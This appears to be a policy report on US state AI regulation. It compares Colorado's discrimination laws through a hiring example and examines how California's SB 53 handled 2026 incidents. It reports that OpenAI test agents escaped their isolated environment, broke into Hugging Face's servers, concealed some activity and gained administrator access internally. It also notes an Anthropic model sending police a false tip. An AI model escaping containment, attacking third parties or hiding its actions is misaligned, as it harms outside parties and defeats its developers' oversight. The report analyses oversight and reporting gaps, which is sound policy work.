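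People who suffer discrimination can still sue under existing anti-discrimination laws. A court would divide responsibility between the developer and deployer according to fault. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. For such uses, neither company can use a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination to the other. Following the 2026 law is no defense against a discrimination claim.

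Legislators removed the 2024 Act's duty of reasonable care and its requirements for risk management programs, impact assessments and annual reviews for discrimination. Companies also no longer have to tell the attorney general when they discover discrimination.

### One rejected job applicant under both laws

Suppose an employer with 300 workers receives 400 applications for a supervisor's job, half from men and half from women. It uses software to rank the résumés, and a recruiter reads only the top 40. One woman ranks 212th. The software misread a date on her résumé and recorded a two-year employment gap that doesn't exist. It also marks applicants down for real gaps, which are more common among the women who applied because some took time off to care for children.

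| | 2024 Act | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Before the employer uses the software | The developer explains how it tested for discrimination. The employer runs a risk program and completes an impact assessment. | The developer describes the software's uses, data and limitations. The employer does not have to assess it. |
| When she applies | The employer tells her that it uses the software and why. | A prominent notice near the application form is enough. |
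| After the rejection | She learns the principal reasons, the software's part in the decision, and the type and source of the data. | Within 30 days, she receives a description of the decision and the software's role, and learns how to request more. |
| The wrong date | She can correct it and appeal to a human where technically feasible. | She can correct it and request human review where commercially reasonable. |
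| The lower ranking of women | The employer must take reasonable care to prevent unlawful discrimination, review the software every year and report any discrimination it finds. | The employer has no duty to look. Existing discrimination law still applies. |

Both laws give her a way to deal with the wrong date, but under the 2026 law correcting it does not automatically change her rank, so she also needs the human review. With 360 rejected applicants, the employer might argue that reviewing every request by hand is not commercially reasonable.

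The lower ranking of women is harder to discover. Suppose the software's top 40 includes 26 of the 200 men (13 percent) and 14 of the 200 women (7 percent). Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an "impact ratio" of about 0.54. Federal agencies have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, though it does not prove discrimination. An annual review under the 2024 Act would probably have revealed the difference, but the 2026 law does not require anyone to do this calculation. The applicant learns about her own rejection but not about the other 399 results, so she may never see a reason to sue.

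### Cost against discovery

Industry groups and Polis had objected to the 2024 Act mainly because of its cost, its vague duties and its effect on small firms. The law firm Proskauer described the Act's requirements for employers as "onerous". The duty of reasonable care was also uncertain, because the Act did not specify how large a difference between groups was acceptable or how much testing was enough.

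The new law reduces these burdens, but as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC*, it applies to organizations of any size, including nonprofits. The 2024 Act exempted many deployers with fewer than 50 employees from its heaviest duties, but the new law drops most of those duties for everyone.

There is little evidence on what compliance would cost. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a national business federation, complained that Colorado had published no numerical estimate of what the draft rules would cost businesses (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year of the state's own work under the 2026 law, based on an additional 0.4 of a full-time position.

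Civil-rights, labor and consumer groups argued that a law requiring notice but not testing leaves bias undiscovered, as would happen in the hiring example. In October, the privacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay asked the attorney general for stronger rules. But the attorney general can only make rules that implement and clarify the law, and probably cannot restore the impact assessments that legislators removed.

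The rules can still affect how many decisions the law covers. Under the October draft, a tool's output is presumed to have influenced a decision if it concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the outcome was consistent with it. A company can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the reviewer independently considered substantial other information. Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, because a careful recruiter may reach the same conclusion as the software for different reasons. That is true, but only the employer has the records that could show why the recruiter decided as they did. Without a presumption, an employer could avoid the law by claiming that its recruiter would have rejected the applicant anyway.

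The Chamber also opposes draft rules that would require deployers to name each source of personal data and disclose a person's final score or rank on request. It argues that tracing every source may be impossible and that people could use scores to work out how a company's model works. These rules would make it easier for the woman in the example to trace the wrong date and learn that she ranked 212th.

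### Evidence from New York City

Since 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required annual bias tests of hiring software used to replace or substantially assist human judgment. An independent auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must publish a summary and notify applicants, but the law does not require the employer to stop using software with poor results.

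Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators look for these documents as job seekers would. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The remaining employers may still have complied with the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that their recruiters had enough discretion to put it outside the law. The study's title refers to the resulting problem that an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law.

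Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and found similar problems. The law left key terms unclear, which let employers and software vendors decide what it covered, and auditors struggled to get the data they needed.

The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in an audit published in December 2025. City officials had checked 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The city relied on complaints to find violations, but its hotline staff misdirected 75 percent of the auditors' test calls.

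So few employers published tests that these findings cannot show whether testing reduces discrimination. They support the California working group's warning about letting companies decide for themselves whether a law applies, and they suggest that officials who wait for complaints will miss violations. Colorado's 2026 law has some of the same weaknesses. Employers will make the first judgment about whether their software materially influences a decision, and the state has budgeted for less than half an additional position. The attorney general's proposed presumption would help with employers' judgments but not with staffing.

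### Other states

Other states have considered rules for AI in important decisions. Virginia's legislature passed a bill similar to Colorado's 2024 Act, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March 2025. An Illinois law in force since January 1, 2026, prohibits employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on workers or applicants. It also requires employers to give notice when they use AI for decisions such as hiring, but it does not require bias audits.

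California's rules on automated decisions, issued under its consumer privacy law, take effect on the same day as Colorado's new law. Zweifel-Keegan explains that they cover only businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue, and only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They generally require businesses to let people opt out or appeal to a human, with exceptions for some hiring tools. In the example above, the software rejects 360 people whose résumés no recruiter reads, so California's definition would probably cover it. If a trained recruiter studied every résumé alongside its ranking and had authority to disagree, California's rules would not apply, but Colorado's law still could if the ranking affected the recruiter's choice.

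## The frontier laws meet their first tests, 2026

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and its first two public tests both involved OpenAI. In February, a watchdog group accused the company of breaking its own safety framework. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers, and California officials concluded that SB 53 did not require a report. The state sued OpenAI in November under much older laws.

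### GPT-5.3-Codex and the wording of a framework

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was in effect treating the model as capable enough to help cause significant harm through cyberattacks.

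The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, argued that this rating triggered another commitment in the framework, OpenAI's promise of special safeguards against a high-risk model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group saw no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place before the release. Breaking such a promise would violate SB 53.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had concluded from tests and the judgment of internal experts that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report that accompanied the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied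 on indirect measures.

The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

If the framework's text allows OpenAI's reading, the company probably complied and benefited from loose drafting. If it does not, the "clarification" was a change to the framework, and SB 53 requires companies to publish and explain such changes. The question of autonomy is harder for outsiders to settle because part of the evidence is the judgment of OpenAI's own staff.

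Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

### Why the Hugging Face intrusion was not reportable

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. OpenAI itself announced the intrusion on July 21.

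Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53, told a State Assembly hearing on August 10 that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The table compares the intrusion with the four kinds of incident that developers must report.

| Reportable under SB 53 | The Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|
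| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or modification, that causes death or injury | No reported death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but no reported harm near the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control of the agents, but no reported death or injury |
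| Deception to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke it, that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | The agents concealed some of their activity; the increase in catastrophic risk is open to dispute |

The lack of casualties rules out the first and third kinds, and the limited damage rules out harm from a catastrophic risk. Deception is harder to rule out because it requires no injury. OpenAI was testing the agents' cybersecurity skills, and such a test is not obviously designed to provoke deception. The state's conclusion therefore seems to depend on whether the agents' conduct showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

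One can reasonably argue that it did not. The agents were trying to get the answers to their test, and Hugging Face is not a power grid or a hospital. But hundreds of agents attacked an outside company without their developer's knowledge and hid part of what they were doing. A model with more dangerous aims would need the same abilities. SB 53 does not define how much the risk must increase, and the developer makes the first judgment about whether to report.

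A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is sensible for an ordinary breach, such as the theft of a customer list, but less persuasive for an attack that a company's own models carried out. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, had a wider concern: "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

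### Would SB 1047 have made a difference?

Senator Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He and several AI safety experts called the 2024 veto a mistake. Assembly Member Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, agreed and compared AI safety to national security, where officials prepare for attacks in advance.

Wiener is probably right about reporting. SB 1047 would have required developers to report incidents of a model acting on its own, even if nobody had been hurt. But the incident had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, and OpenAI could still have disputed that this one did.

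It is less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the intrusion. Reporting an incident can't prevent it, and OpenAI has said it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. The bill's shutdown and audit duties were more relevant, and Calvin argues that mandatory audits and additional precautions could have helped prevent losses of control. Whether an audit would have found the weakness in time depends on its timing and scope.

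Governor Newsom's office replied that critics were ignoring SB 53, which it said "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Two members of Congress who had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they did not regret opposing the bill.

### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, and in 2025 it asked California to accept European or federal commitments in place of the state's own rules. On August 21, 2026, it asked the state to strengthen SB 53. OpenAI was the first major AI company to call for changes to the law, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026).

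OpenAI proposed that developers monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training or evaluation. It defined these incidents as conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger protections throughout development to stop models from circumventing a company's internal security.

This definition would fit the Hugging Face intrusion well, and it would remove the need to wait for an injury. But it covers only harm to third parties. The state alleges that OpenAI's agents also gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. The definition would exclude an incident like that, although such an incident may be an earlier warning of the same problem. It would also exclude the false tip about an unsolved murder that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police, because sending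 a tip requires no break-in.

The proposal came ten days before California legislators' last regular day to pass bills in 2026. The gap seems to have remained open. At a hearing in late October, legislators questioned AI executives and called for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). In November, a group of policy researchers still listed serious-incident reporting among the things California needed to improve.

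### California sues under general law

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which lets public officials go to court to stop conduct that endangers or interferes with a whole community. The title page does not cite SB 53.

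Bonta's first main claim is that OpenAI misled customers and the public by promising secure test environments and constant monitoring while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. His second is that the testing itself endangers anyone with a computer connected to the internet. He alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards when it experiments with models, and calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable". He wants the court to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

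General law has clear advantages over SB 53 for the state. It has no threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and it lets a judge order a company to change how it tests models. SB 53's fines are small for a company of OpenAI's size, and a developer can follow that law and still run a test that the state considers reckless.

Bonta alleges in the lawsuit that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies and made misleading statements about safety. SB 53 would cover the same conduct if those policies were part of OpenAI's published framework or the statements concerned catastrophic risk. The Unfair Competition Law also allows claims based on violations of other laws, so the case could still include a claim based on an SB 53 violation.

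The disadvantage of general law is that it works late and its outcome is hard to predict. With no detailed rule to apply, a judge will have to decide what safeguards would have been adequate, and other developers will learn what the law required of them only from the result. The state also struggled to get information. Bonta says OpenAI answered subpoenas largely with public material and redacted summaries, though it did tell his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state got that figure through the attorney general's inquiries, after SB 53's reporting system had failed to capture even the best-known case.

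OpenAI objected that Bonta was singling it out for a problem that all the major AI labs have recognized. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. Other companies have had similar incidents, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed some within days of OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI's objection to being singled out is therefore fair, but it does not answer the claim that the company misdescribed its own precautions.

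Four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, treat the problem as industry-wide. Their lawsuit, set out in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They argue that none has a realistic plan to prevent continued harm from its models. Unlike Bonta, the groups must show that they themselves lost money or property, because the Unfair Competition Law requires this of private plaintiffs.

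### Illinois adds yearly audits

When Newsom signed SB 53, he presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to *California's SB 53*, an explainer by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. Illinois followed the blueprint but added yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, a requirement that California had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026, fifteen days before OpenAI announced the Hugging Face intrusion.

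The audits respond to an earlier criticism of SB 53. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, pointed out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. The group expected enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The February dispute fits this prediction. A watchdog group raised concerns based on public documents, and nobody outside OpenAI could check the company's judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. An auditor with access to the test results could have checked it.

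The inquiry into the July intrusion shows why the terms of access matter. OpenAI allowed two AI research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate but, according to Mission Local, restricted them to 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13. OpenAI had already noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the failures. Calvin praised their report but said it hardly discussed OpenAI's "organizational failures". A legally mandated auditor could ask about those failures if the law lets the auditor, not the company, set the scope.

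A company with vague commitments will easily pass an audit that checks only whether it follows its own framework, even if the auditor has full access. Auditors may also struggle to get the data they need, as they did with hiring software in New York City.

### What the Carnegie researchers would change

*Trust but Verify*, a report by Singer and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines how California should put SB 53 into practice. They think the law's basic design is sound. They describe an evidence dilemma in which governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53's disclosures are meant to supply evidence for later laws.

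But they call SB 53 only a "critical first step". They think California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research and could then improve itself very quickly. Several basic questions remain unsettled, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency.

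The evidence argument is a good reason to begin with disclosure, but only if the disclosure rules produce evidence. In the law's first year, the public learned of the most informative incident because OpenAI chose to announce it. Singer and colleagues' recommendation on incident reports is therefore the most urgent of the three. Legislators could probably also carry it out fastest, by dropping the injury requirement for incidents involving loss of control or stolen weights.

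Several contributors have ties to the institutions involved. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led Newsom's expert group, has since joined Anthropic, and Michael Chen now works at California's Office of Emergency Services. Dean Ball, a member of the advisory group, has moved to OpenAI. The report discloses these moves and states that the work preceded them.

### A federal line between development and use

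Congress could make much of this state activity moot. A draft federal bill from June 2026 would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. Its effect would depend on how it separated the development of AI from its use:

- **Development.** SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are the clearest examples, because they concern how companies test, secure and document their largest models.
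- **Use.** Colorado's duties for deployers belong here, as do California's privacy rules on automated decisions and the Illinois law against discriminatory uses of AI in employment.
- **Both.** Colorado also requires developers to document their tools for deployers. SB 53 requires a report when a developer releases a model, and covers risks from the developer's own internal use.

MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, similarly distinguishes SB 53, which binds developers, from laws aimed at deployers. This doesn't exactly match the distinction between rules for the largest developers and rules for deployed systems. A developer that uses its own model to screen job applicants is also a deployer, and Colorado's documentation duty binds developers but concerns the later use of their systems.

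The case for the line is that a company trains a model once and offers it in every state, so one state's rules on training affect the whole country, while a decision by a landlord or an employer mostly affects people nearby. Industry groups that objected to California's bills had also wanted rules based on a model's setting and use. Khanna, a California Democrat, also prefers national rules for development, but he wants a federal AI Safety Institute with the power to regulate how companies train models, which differs from suspending state laws without replacing them.

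The Hugging Face intrusion is a strong argument against a suspension of that kind. It happened during testing, which is part of development, so the suspension would block the laws most relevant to it. Laws about hiring or lending would not have applied. How a suspension would affect California's lawsuit is uncertain. Bonta is using unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are not AI laws, to regulate how a company tests its models, and OpenAI could argue that a broadly worded suspension covers that use.

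*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reported on November 16 that a comprehensive AI bill was still before Congress, despite support from companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. Any bill that does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress. Its supporters would then have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will hold the majority after winning both houses in November, and would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Until a federal law passes, the state laws stand, and New York's takes effect on January 1.
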